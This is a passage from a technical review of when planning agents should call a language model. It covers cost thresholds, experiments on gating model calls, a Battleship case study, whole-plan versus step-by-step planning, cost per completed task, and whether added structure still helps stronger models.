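The rule behind all these parts is to call the model when the expected improvement from its answer exceeds the price of the call. If Δ is the improvement, c the price and z everything the system knows beforehand, the system should call when

E[Δ | z] > c.

The price includes the time that the truck spends waiting.

Park and colleagues turn this into a threshold on the chance of error. Suppose the next action is wrong with probability p, the answer corrects a wrong action with probability r, and a correction is worth G. The expected improvement is then about p × r × G, so the call is worth making when

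p > c / (r × G).

If a wrong action costs $20, a model call costs 10 cents and the model corrects half of the wrong actions, the system should call the model whenever the chance of error is above 1%.

This formula leaves out the right actions that the answer spoils. Let d be the probability that the answer replaces a right action with a wrong one, and suppose that this also costs G. The condition becomes

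p > (d + c / G) / (r + d).

If the model spoils only one right action in twenty, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to 10%. Nearly all of the increase comes from d, since the threshold would be 9% even if the call were free. With c = 0, the formula becomes p > d / (r + d), the condition that Vasudev and colleagues derive for whole runs. So a planner that is rarely wrong should rarely call the model, however cheap calls become. A better model lowers the threshold more than a cheaper one does, because it raises r and lowers d.

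The value of a call also depends on whether the answer could change the next action. Suppose the truck is in Paris with the package on board. London has a north dock and a south dock, only one of which will be open, and the planner gives each a 50% chance, so it is as uncertain as it can be. But the road to both docks is the same until the edge of London, six hours away. Whichever dock the model names, the next action is to drive to London, so the call isn't worth paying for.

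Six hours later the truck reaches the fork. The planner is as uncertain as it was in Paris, so a gate that measures only uncertainty would treat the two places the same, but now the answer matters. A wrong turn adds two hours, so guessing adds one hour on average. If the model is right 80% of the time, following its answer reduces the average delay to 0.4 hours. At $50 an hour for the truck and driver, the call saves $30.

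An uncertainty gate can also stay shut when a mistake would be expensive. If a planner is 95% sure that a crate of vaccine can travel without refrigeration, the gate would probably not call the model. But if the crate is worth $10,000, the 5% chance of spoiling it is an expected loss of $500.

Shihab and colleagues estimate the value of a call before making it. Their system predicts which answers the model might give and how likely each one is, works out what it would do after each, and compares the average result with what it would do without asking. In simplified form,

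V = Σ P(y) × Q(action after answer y) − Q(action without asking),

where Q is the estimated value of an action. The system calls the model if V − β ≥ c, where β is a safety margin for errors in the estimate. In Paris, every answer leads to the same action, so V is zero.

### What the gates in recent experiments control

Most experiments on gates in 2026 do not have a symbolic planner in charge.

| Study | Acts by default | What the gate calls | What opens the gate |
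|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Son | Symbolic planner | Language model | Low confidence after poor predictions |
| *Inspire or Predict?* | Symbolic planner | Language model | The planner finds no plan |
| Piatrashyn and colleagues | Smaller language model | Larger language model | The smaller model's uncertainty |
| Park and colleagues | Language model | The same model as critic | Closely matched actions |
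| Monteiro and colleagues | Trained policy | Language model | The policy's uncertainty |
| Shihab and colleagues | Policy that is still learning | Language model | Predicted value of the answer |

The last four test whether gating works in general. They can't show how much a symbolic planner gains from it, because a planner makes different mistakes than a small language model or a trained policy does.

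In ReDAct, the smaller model reasons and proposes an action, and the gate looks at how much probability it gave to the words of that action. If the probability is too low, the larger model reasons afresh and its action stands. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. As a control, they also deferred at random moments, with about the same number of calls in ALFWorld and somewhat more in MiniGrid. These are the success rates with Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one:

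| Who decides | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Smaller model, deferring at random | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Smaller model, deferring when uncertain | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Larger model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the gated system matched GPT-5.2 with 1,447 large-model calls instead of 9,898, or about 15%. In MiniGrid, it used 18% as many calls and fell four points short. Calling the larger model at random produced most of the improvement in both environments. In ALFWorld, the gate beat random calls by 3.8 points, but the random result alone has a standard error of 2.6, so the evidence that the gate picks good moments is modest. The gate also tended to call the larger model late in ALFWorld episodes, when the smaller model had already gone far wrong.

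Selective critique produced a bigger difference. Park and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld both to act and to critique, with the critic able to suggest a different action. The system also fine-tuned the acting model on its own successful episodes as it went. When a gate called the critic only at some steps, the system finished 78.3% of tasks using about 56,000 tokens each. It finished 62.0% using 282,000 tokens when the critic commented on every step, and 33.0% with no critic. Constant critique probably did worse because it interfered with steps that were already fine and made the input longer. A separate always-on method with the same fine-tuning reached 74.2% at 341,000 tokens, so the gated system's lead in accuracy may be small, but it used far fewer tokens. Critic calls per episode also fell from 2.85 early in the test to 1.10 late, as the acting model learned from the corrections.

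Monteiro and colleagues tested ASK on FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. They ran the policy 100 times on each state with random parts of its network switched off and measured how uncertain and how varied the results were. When uncertainty was high, ASK called a Qwen model, which saw the policy's suggested action and could replace it. On new maps of the size the policy had trained on, the language model did not improve the score. On the largest maps, the policy alone scored 0.79, and no version of ASK did better. A 3-billion-parameter model overruled the policy more often than the other models did and lowered the score to 0.71.

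The policy alone scored almost zero on maps smaller than those it had trained on. With a 32- or 72-billion-parameter model to consult, the system scored 0.95 on the smallest maps and between 0.58 and 0.68 on seven-by-seven ones. These results support combining a policy with a language model in unfamiliar places, but they don't test choosing when to call the model, because the gate was open on every step.

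Shihab and colleagues ran the strictest test and got the least favorable results. A policy learned to find objects in the simulated rooms of BabyAI with advice from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On the task GoToObj with the smaller model, the average scores over 20 random seeds were 0.093 with no advice, 0.056 with advice on every step, 0.087 with a gate based on uncertainty, and 0.122 with a gate based on predicted value. The predicted-value gate called the model 75 times, compared with about 3,400 times for advice on every step. On a second task, GoToLocal, it did no better than no advice but still made about 60 calls.

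The researchers then tested whether the gate had picked the right moments to call the model. They gave the same number of calls to a system that used them all early in each episode, and it did as well on both tasks with both advisers. Random timing did clearly worse in only one of four comparisons. So the gain came from calling rarely, and there is no good evidence that the gate's timing helped. Raising the penalty for each call did reduce the number of calls. On GoToObj, the system made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05.

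### Can a system tell when it is wrong?

The main objection to this view is that a gate can work only as well as the signal that triggers it, and a system that makes a mistake may not notice. Recognising a failing run, recognising a bad step and predicting where help would be useful are different abilities, and the evidence for them gets weaker in that order.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, collected 1,864 runs by two open models on three benchmarks. They went back to every step except the last and intervened in four ways, such as adding a critic's feedback or an action from a stronger model. They let the agent finish each time, which gave about 82,000 alternative endings. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the best combination of uncertainty signals picked out the failed run from a pair of one failed and one successful run 73%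 of the time.

Even that may overstate how well failure predictors work. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that when researchers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks. A gate has to recognise that the current attempt is going wrong, which is harder.

Uncertainty signals are no better at judging single steps. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as good or bad, and their best signal gave a bad step a higher uncertainty score than a good one 71% of the time.

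The signals barely predict which steps would benefit from help. Li, Duan and colleagues ranked the steps within the failed AppWorld runs by each signal and by how much an intervention there helped, then compared the two rankings. With advice drawn from past failures, the best signal had a median rank correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Interventions at random steps also lowered the scores of successful runs, by up to 14 points for one model and 32 for the other.

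High uncertainty can even be a reason not to call the model. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's uncertainty relates to the benefit of extra computation, using three models in six environments. On the fact-checking test FEVER, more uncertainty went with less benefit for Phi-3.5 (correlation −0.16) and more benefit for Llama-3.1 (+0.43). In environments with a strong signal, a gate that assumed the wrong direction lost 23 to 37 points. Their explanation is that a model can be uncertain because it has several good options, which more thinking can compare, or because it lacks information, which more thinking can't supply. So the model may help when the planner can't choose between two routes, but if nobody knows where the package is, it makes more sense to phone the crew.

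Better calibration doesn't solve this. A signal is calibrated if about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% go wrong, and likewise for other ratings. Vasudev and colleagues adjusted their failure predictor and roughly halved its calibration error for two of the three agents, but the interventions still didn't help on question-answering or assistant tasks. A calibrated signal gives p, but the rule for a call also needs r and d. Shihab and colleagues did try to estimate the value of each call, but their safety margin covered the true error in only 47% of the cases that mattered, against a target of 90%. A refitted margin covered 85%. The margin their theory guaranteed was so wide that the gate never opened.

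A gate can instead learn the value of a call from experience. Li, Duan and colleagues trained one on their table of alternative endings and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It beat the unmodified agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. In AppWorld with Gemma, it gained 4.4 points on completed runs, while ReDAct's rule for when to step in gained 0.3. But building the table requires a simulator that can restart from any step, and a depot can't rerun a truck's trip to test a different decision.

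Supporters of the fourth view can reply that almost all of this evidence concerns language models judging their own answers. A symbolic planner has firmer signals. For example, it predicts that the package is in the truck, and the crew's report either agrees or doesn't. When a complete search finds no plan, the written model has no solution. But a prediction error appears only after the truck has left, and a wrong goal causes no error. An error also doesn't show that a language model could fix it. The large experiments on alternative endings all used language-model agents, so how well a planner's signals predict the value of a call is still unknown.

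Designers can run a small pilot to check whether model calls help on average. Vasudev and colleagues suggest running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention to measure r, the share of failures it rescues, and d, the share of successes it spoils. The intervention helps on average only if the agent's failure rate without it is above d / (r + d). In their ALFWorld pilot, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the intervention could help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. The agent they tested failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. With the same r and d, a planner that succeeds on 90% of tasks would drop to about 41%.

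## Do model calls finish more tasks or only sharpen single decisions?

A model call can improve the next action without making the agent any more likely to finish the task. Jeong and Son measured both effects in a Battleship experiment. The agent must hit all 14 ship cells on an eight-by-eight grid within 40 shots, and it can ask up to 15 questions, whose answers are unreliable. A symbolic planner chose its own shots and questions and won 40 of 54 games without any model calls. Jeong and Son then added a layer that lets the agent revise its policy mid-game, either by using a ready-made revision or by asking a language model for one.

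| Version | Wins in 54 games | F1 | Questions per game | Turns with a model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the revision layer | 40 | 0.539 | 11.9 | 0% |
| Revision layer added but switched off | 31 | 0.552 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Ready-made revisions | 30 | 0.551 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Revisions by a language model | 29 | 0.557 | 8.9 | 4.3% |

F1 measures how accurate the agent's shots are. It combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship cells found, and for h hits in s shots it equals

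F1 = 2h / (s + 14).

The version with the highest F1 won the fewest games.

### When the agent may revise its policy

Before each move the planner predicts the result, and afterwards it compares the prediction with what happened. It keeps two running averages. P tracks how often its predictions were wrong, and C tracks how far its stated probabilities were from the results. Its confidence is

1 − (P + C) / 2.

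With the default settings, the agent can revise its policy only if three conditions hold:

- Confidence has been below 0.72 for at least two turns in a row.
- The three-turn cooldown after the last revision has run out.
- A preview in the simulator predicts that the revision will improve the agent's position by at least 0.01.

These conditions don't always filter out brief dips in confidence as they should. Suppose the planner is finishing off a ship and correctly gives each shot an 80% chance of hitting. Both averages start at 0.20, and each new error makes up a quarter of the updated average. A miss counts as an error of 1 in P and 0.8 in C, and a hit as 0 in P and 0.2 in C.

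| Shot | Result | P | C | Confidence | Turns in a row below 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | Miss | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | Hit | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 3 | Hit | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0 |

After the second shot, confidence has been low for two turns, so only the preview can still stop a revision. A revision would change a policy that was working. A shot with an 80% chance of hitting misses one time in five, the second shot hit, and confidence is back above the threshold one turn later.

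### Revisions without a language model

The ready-made revisions are three presets that change the settings for shooting and asking questions. They made almost no difference over all 54 games, with 30 wins instead of 31.

Revision changed F1 more on some boards than the average suggests. Each version played each of the 18 boards three times. Revision raised the average F1 by 0.140 on one board, where wins went from one of three games to all three, and by 0.076 to 0.099 on three others. It lowered F1 by 0.148 on the worst board and by about 0.08 on two more.

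Jeong and Son think the presets work but the gate opens at the wrong times. On the boards with the largest gains, revisions came early in the game or after a cluster of hits, when the agent had been unsure for several turns. On the boards with the largest losses, revisions came during brief dips like the one above and diverted shots from a target the agent had already located. If so, a stricter gate should keep the gains and avoid the losses.

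The evidence for this is thin. A revision that changed the agent's shots at random would also help on some boards and hurt on others, especially with only three games per board. In the game that Jeong and Son describe in detail, the agent revised its policy on turns 2, 12 and 15 and won in 32 shots, with an F1 of 0.609. Without revision it ran out of shots after nine hits, with an F1 of 0.333. Averaged over three games, the difference of 0.276 is 0.092, exactly the gain reported for that board, so revision made no net difference in the other two games.

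Their chart of the changes covers only 12 of the 18 boards, which they took from lists of the largest gains and losses. It shows a group of gains and a group of losses with little in between, but choosing boards this way would leave that gap anyway. A fairer test would adjust the gate on some boards and then try it on new ones.

### Revisions by a language model

In the last version, a language model chose the revision when the gate opened. It did so on 101 turns, or about twice per game. Compared with no revision, average F1 rose by 0.005, but the agent won two fewer games.

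Average F1 can rise while wins fall because the last hit adds little to the score. An agent that wins with its fortieth shot scores 0.519, only 0.037 more than one that runs out of shots with a single cell left. Winning in 30 shots instead of 32 adds 0.028, so three improvements of that size more than offset two narrow losses.

This pattern fits the idea that model calls sharpen single decisions without finishing more tasks, but two games are too few to establish it. If two equally good agents each won about 55% of their games, the difference between them over 54 games would have a standard deviation of about five games. Jeong and Son's own smaller run pointed the other way:

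| Games | Confidence threshold | Turns with a model call | F1 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 or 0.5 | 0% | 0.522 | 9 |
| 18 | 0.72 | 1.1% | 0.515 | 9 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 4.6% | 0.569 | 11 |
| 54 | 0 | 0% | 0.552 | 31 |
| 54 | 1.0 | 4.3% | 0.557 | 29 |

Reliably detecting a true difference of two games in 54 would take roughly 2,800 independent games per version. That is feasible in a simulator, because two calls per game would total fewer than 6,000 calls.

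With a threshold of 1.0, any confidence short of perfect counts as low, so the agent is almost always "unsure". The cooldown alone would allow a call about every third turn, but the gate opened far less often, so the preview and the need for a suitable revision must have blocked most of the potential calls. The 4.3% therefore measures how often a revision looked better in the simulator and gives almost no information about how often the planner was uncertain. At the default threshold of 0.72, the system called the model on about one turn in 90 and gained nothing.

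Jeong and Son also used a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, which they ran on their own hardware and describe as having 9 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 4* describes it as a model for mobile devices with an effective size of 4 billion parameters. A frontier model might choose better revisions, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

### Where the missing wins went

Jeong and Son attribute the lost wins to the limited number of turns in each game. In their view, questions turn borderline games into wins, and a revision that improves the agent's aim may use up turns that the agent would have spent on well-timed questions. The planner without the revision layer asked 11.9 questions per game, and the versions with it asked 8 to 9.

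This explanation poorly fits the drop from 31 wins to 29, because the version with the language model asked more questions than the one without revisions (8.9 against 8.0) and still won fewer games. Its questions may have come at worse moments, but Jeong and Son did not test that.

The much larger fall, from 40 wins to 31, happened with revision switched off, so revisions could not have competed with the questions. When Jeong and Son added the revision layer, they also split the agent's questions into three allowances instead of two and added an "exploit threshold", which presumably sets when the agent shoots instead of asking. Every version averaged fewer than the 15 questions allowed, so the agent's own rules probably restricted its questions more than the game's limit did.

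Jeong and Son acknowledge this confound and do not attribute the whole fall to the revision layer. The nine-game gap is nearly twice the standard deviation expected from chance, so it is probably real. Giving every version the same question rules would show how much of the gap comes from the questions.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a small pilot study, shows more directly how planning can use up a fixed budget. It gave an 8-billion-parameter model questions that take four linked look-ups to answer, with a normal limit of 12 steps. In some versions, the model first split the question into subtasks. Four subtasks leave three steps each, just enough to search once, read a paragraph and answer. If one search in five needs a second try, all four subtasks succeed at the first try only 41% of the time. In the versions with verification, the agent answered correctly in 1 of 12 runs with a plan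 and 12 of 15 without one.

Those rates are rough because the study repeated only five questions. The plans also failed because a wrong answer to one subtask carried over into the next. Such a plan can leave too few steps to finish even when each subtask looks sensible.

### How far ahead to plan in one call

Designers also have to choose how many actions the model plans in each call. An agent that plans one step at a time can react to every result, but it needs a call for every step. An agent that writes the whole plan needs one call, plus another whenever something goes wrong.

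*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that plans step by step with one that writes all its searches at once and plans again only if a search fails. Both answered about 3,000 questions by searching databases or documents, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. They used the same tools, examples and limits. The paper tested four models on five sets of questions, three times each.

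In 17 of the 20 combinations, accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. The step-by-step agent read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens. These are four of the combinations, with average input tokens per question. GraphQ and HotpotQA had the largest accuracy gaps in each direction.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, whole plan | Accuracy, step by step | Tokens, whole plan | Tokens, step by step |
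|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| WebQSP, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 72.9% | 7,092 | 22,391 |
| GraphQ, Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Gemini 3 Flash did worse when it planned one step at a time because it often got stuck. On GraphQ, it repeated an identical search on 35.8% of the questions when planning this way and on none when it wrote whole plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to rethink its approach after a failure if it has to write the rest of its plan, and tends to try the same thing again if it has to name only the next step.

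They also made the tools stricter, for example by having the database reject names that didn't match exactly. Both kinds of agent usually lost about the same amount of accuracy, although step-by-step agents should cope better because they see every error immediately. Gemini 3 Flash lost more when it worked step by step.

These results apply to tasks with clear failures. The whole-plan agent replans when a search returns nothing, but not when it returns the wrong person. At a depot, such an agent would notice if the crew reported a missing package but not if they loaded the wrong one. Otani and colleagues also say that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration, when an agent can't know what to look for until it has looked around. The step-by-step agent did best in Muriki and colleagues' simulated home, where objects had moved.

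Websites lie somewhere between a database and a home. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded how people completed 794 tasks in the web simulator WebArena and compared two agents with those records:

| Measure | Step by step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that match the human record | 82% | 58% |
| Actions carried out on the intended page element | 82% | 90% |
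| Deviations from the human record that the agent recovered from | 36% | 31% |
| Average number of steps (people needed 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| Tasks completed | 38.4% | 36.3% |

One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The whole-plan agent's plan didn't include switching the map to walking directions, but a person who could see the page switched it at once.

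Different agents score best on the two single-step measures, and neither measure predicts completion well. A 24-point gap in matching human steps comes with a two-point gap in completed tasks, and the two-point gap could be chance. The measures predict completion poorly partly because a step can differ from what a person did and still be right. But many runs also ended because the agent repeated an action, gave invalid commands or ran out of steps, which a high average score per step doesn't prevent.

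### Guessing or looking first

An agent that can't see everything also has to choose whether to plan on guesses. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested this with a coin in a nine-room building. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. A cautious agent planned only as far as the connections it had seen, usually to the next unexplored room. A committed agent guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when it hit a wall.

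In some runs the committed agents also had statistics about the buildings, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. A hybrid agent started by guessing and became cautious after a set number of failures. The table gives averages for three models on 100 puzzles each. A failed attempt is a plan that ends in an impossible move.

| Agent | Puzzles solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
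|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Committed, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Committed, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The completion rate doesn't distinguish these agents because the puzzles are easy to solve eventually. A breadth-first search with no language model and no statistics also solved all 100. The agents differ in how many model calls and failed moves they make, so the best choice depends on how much a failed move matters relative to a model call. The cautious agent averages 4.4 calls and 0.04 failed moves per puzzle, while the committed agent with statistics averages 2.5 calls and 1.5 failed moves. The committed agent is the better choice if a failed move counts for less than about 1.2 model calls. Without statistics, it is better only if a failed move counts for less than about a fifth of a call.

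An agent can guess on a website, where a wrong click may cost less than a model call, but a depot should call the model before sending out a truck, because a trip to the wrong city costs far more than the call. Huang, Cao and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend cautious planning where failures are expensive or permanent, but they tested only simulated rooms and households.

The statistics were also better than a real depot could expect, because the researchers computed them from the test puzzles. The models treated them almost as facts. When the models wrote PDDL files for a symbolic planner, they included the connections with the highest probability most often. Gemini 3 Flash put some back in after finding that they didn't exist. Its plans also contradicted known facts more often with statistics (0.79 times per puzzle) than without them (0.47). If the statistics were out of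 date, committed agents would probably fail much more often.

### Cost per completed task

The cost of a finished task combines the price of an attempt with its chance of success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct answer as

v = C / R,

where C is the average cost of an attempt, including attempts that fail, and R is the share of attempts that succeed. The formula rests on the same arithmetic as retries with a verifier, so it assumes that tries are independent. *Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the same measure to agents and computes C from the numbers of input and output tokens and their prices.

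A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per completed task. Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per attempted delivery and completes 20% of them, while a larger one costs 30 cents and completes 75%. Each completed delivery then costs 50 cents with the small model and 40 cents with the larger one. If each failure also sends a truck back at a cost of $1, the small model's cost rises to $4.50 per completed delivery, because it fails four times for each success. The larger model fails once for every three successes, so its cost rises to only about 73 cents.

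By the same formula, extra model calls that raise the cost of an attempt by 50% lower the cost per success only if the success rate rises by more than half, for example from 40% to over 60%. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, where a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, and self-refinement, where it revises its own answer. With the models of 2024 and early 2025, these methods rarely lowered the cost of a correct answer. In Battleship, the planner with model revisions used about 3.5 model calls per win, while the planner without them won more games and made no model calls.

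In the tests by Otani and colleagues, planning the whole task at once usually took fewer input tokens per correct answer than planning step by step. On GraphQ, Gemini 3 Flash used about 21,000 with whole plans and 97,000 step by step. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B was almost ten points more accurate step by step, but it used 55,000 input tokens per correct answer that way and 46,000 with whole plans. It also produced more output tokens with whole plans, and those cost more than input tokens. If they cost four times as much, the two methods cost the same per correct answer.

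Failed runs often use more resources than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of software agents, found that the median failed run read 181,806 tokens and the median completed run 81,510. If half the runs failed and these medians were typical, agents would read about 263,000 tokens per completed task, more than three times as many as in one successful run. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and took about four times as long. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token in that study, but it averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for DeepSeek-V3.2.

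The average can also mislead when some tasks are much harder than others, which is probably why retries in the tests by Stechly and colleagues fell short of the theory. *AIChipBench* (2026) therefore treats cost per accepted design as a summary of past attempts, which predicts the cost of future retries only under assumptions about how attempts vary. The measure is undefined if no attempt succeeds.

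The cost ranking of models can change with the definition of a completed task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When only tasks solved in all 20 attempts counted, GPT-5.4 was the cheapest, at $6.80 per task, followed by Astra at $7.45 and then Sol. A depot that can repeat a failed booking at no cost should use the price per success, but one that gets a single chance at each delivery has more reason to pay for a model that succeeds consistently.

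## Does explicit structure still help stronger models?

Many of the models in the experiments so far were much weaker than the best available at the time. A planner, simulator or checker that makes up for a weak model's failures might add nothing to a strong one, and a depot that built one could find it unnecessary with next year's model. To see how likely that is, researchers have to keep the structure fixed and change the model.

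### Battleship players of different strength

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) had three language models play Battleship with the same limits on shots and questions as before. Llama-4-Scout is a small model, GPT-4o is larger, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model. In every game, a separate copy of GPT-5 saw the whole board and answered the player's questions with yes or no.

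The structure was a program that keeps a sample of the boards that fit the shots so far. After each answer, the program multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, because it assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. Three rules use these weights, and each takes one decision away from the language model:

- **Questions.** The model suggests up to ten questions, and a short piece of code works out the answer to each one on every sampled board. If boards with a share p of the total weight give a yes, the question is worth H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1) bits, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The program asks the most valuable question. One with even odds is worth 0.53 bits, and one with a 10% chance of a yes is worth 0.21.
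- **Shots.** The program fires at the cell that holds a ship on the largest weighted share of boards.
- **Timing.** The program asks a question if 0.95 times the best hit chance it expects after the answer is higher than the best hit chance now. If the best shot now has a 40% chance and an answer would raise that to 45% on average, it asks. If an answer would raise it only to 42%, it shoots.

The first version of the paper, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), gives the average F1 over 54 games for each combination of rules:

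| Decisions the program takes over | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Questions, shots and timing | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tried |

GPT-5 led Llama-4-Scout by 0.349 without the program, but with the question and shot rules, the best and worst of the three models were only 0.031 apart. Most of the weaker models' gain came from the shot rule. A program that fired at the most likely cell and asked no questions scored 0.614 without any language model, far above GPT-4o alone and level with the human players (0.615). Llama-4-Scout's useful contribution was therefore its questions, which account for most of the difference between 0.614 and 0.764.

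Better questions alone barely improved Llama-4-Scout's play. The question rule nearly doubled the information in the model's average question, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, and cut the share of questions that revealed nothing from 18.5% to 0.2%. The model's F1 rose by only 0.026, apparently because it could not turn the answers into good shots.

In Guess Who?, better questions did help on their own. The player asks eight yes-or-no questions about 100 characters and then makes a single guess. Eight answers can distinguish at most 256 characters, so the player can't waste many questions. The question rule raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 73%. Adding a second rule that chose the guess raised the rates to 72% and 90%.

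GPT-5 gained little from either rule in Battleship, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something equivalent in its own reasoning. But it still had room to improve, because it used only about eight of its 15 questions even though F1 doesn't penalise asking them. The timing rule made the two weaker models use nearly all 15, so it might have helped GPT-5 too. Grand and colleagues didn't test this because of the cost.

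### What the rules did to the bill

Over the 54 games, GPT-5 playing alone cost $143.83. Llama-4-Scout with all three rules cost $1.44, about 1% as much, and beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on the same boards. GPT-4o with all three rules cost $50.82, about 35% as much. These figures count every token at the player's own price, so they exclude the cost of the GPT-5 copy that answered the questions.

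The rules also changed the cost of running GPT-5. With the shot rule, its games cost $82.97, 42% less than before, and its F1 stayed about the same. The question rule needs ten suggestions for each question asked, and raised the cost to $368.24 without improving the score. Having a program do part of a strong model's work can therefore save money even when it doesn't improve the result.

Grand and colleagues also tested how well models answered 931 questions that people had asked during the game. Each model either answered directly or reasoned first and wrote a Python function to compute the answer from the board. Reasoning and writing code raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 52.5% to 82.8%, and Claude Opus 4's from 86.8% to 94.4%. GPT-5 improved only from 92.4% to 94.0%, and o3 fell from 92.8% to 91.4%. These two models had little left to gain, since their direct answers were already about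 as accurate as those of the people who had answered the same questions (92.5%).

### From written notes to a checked simulator

The rules of Battleship are simple enough that Grand and colleagues could write the program by hand. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover what its actions do, without being told the rules or the goal. The score, which has a maximum of 100, compares the number of actions the agent takes on each finished level with the number people needed when they first played the game.

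Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. All four ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and each adds a requirement to the one before:

1. The textual agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
2. The executable agent must also maintain a simulator and a planner in Python, in any form it likes.
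3. The simplification agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its simulator with general rules.
4. The verification agent must fit its simulator to a fixed template. It also receives programs that replay every recorded attempt and compare the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

Even the textual agent could write and run throwaway scripts, so the experiment measures what an agent gains from having to maintain a simulator. It did not test agents that can't use code.

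Rodionov ran each version with gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 at high and extra-high reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, with the number of unfinished levels out of 183 in brackets.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.2 (85) | 33.5 (92) | 30.6 (88) | 39.2 (78) |
| gpt-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (71) | 44.7 (73) | 53.1 (59) | 53.7 (45) |
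| gpt-5.5, high | 58.9 (36) | 51.2 (53) | 58.4 (34) | 65.6 (22) |
| gpt-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (17) | 69.7 (17) | 73.1 (14) | 74.8 (12) |

These are the tokens used over all 25 games, in millions. Rodionov weighted them by price, so a new input token counts as a sixth of an output token and a cached input token as a sixtieth.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
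|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 81 | 66 | 127 | 148 |
| gpt-5.4, extra high | 98 | 104 | 177 | 204 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 63 | 54 | 138 | 205 |
| gpt-5.5, extra high | 68 | 74 | 163 | 222 |

The newer model added about 24 points and the higher effort added about 14, averaged over the four versions. Going from written notes to the full set of checks added 2.3 to 13.1 points and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens.

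Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator, by itself, lowered the score in three of the four settings, by as much as 7.7 points with gpt-5.5 at high effort. Rodionov suggests that work on the simulator took effort away from solving the game. The simplification prompts raised the score in every setting except the weakest model at the lowest effort, where the agent may not yet have had a stable simulator to simplify. The verification agent scored highest in all four settings, but its gain can't be attributed to the replay checks alone because the template was added at the same time.

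For gpt-5.4 with plain notes, switching to gpt-5.5 was a better choice than adding the checks. With plain notes, gpt-5.5 scored 19 to 20 points higher than gpt-5.4 did with every check, and used less than half as many tokens. At list price, gpt-5.5 costs twice as much per token, but its total cost is still 14% lower at high effort and 33% lower at extra-high effort.

### The same comparison with gpt-5.6-sol

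Rodionov later ran the textual and verification agents with a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, using an updated version of the harness for both.

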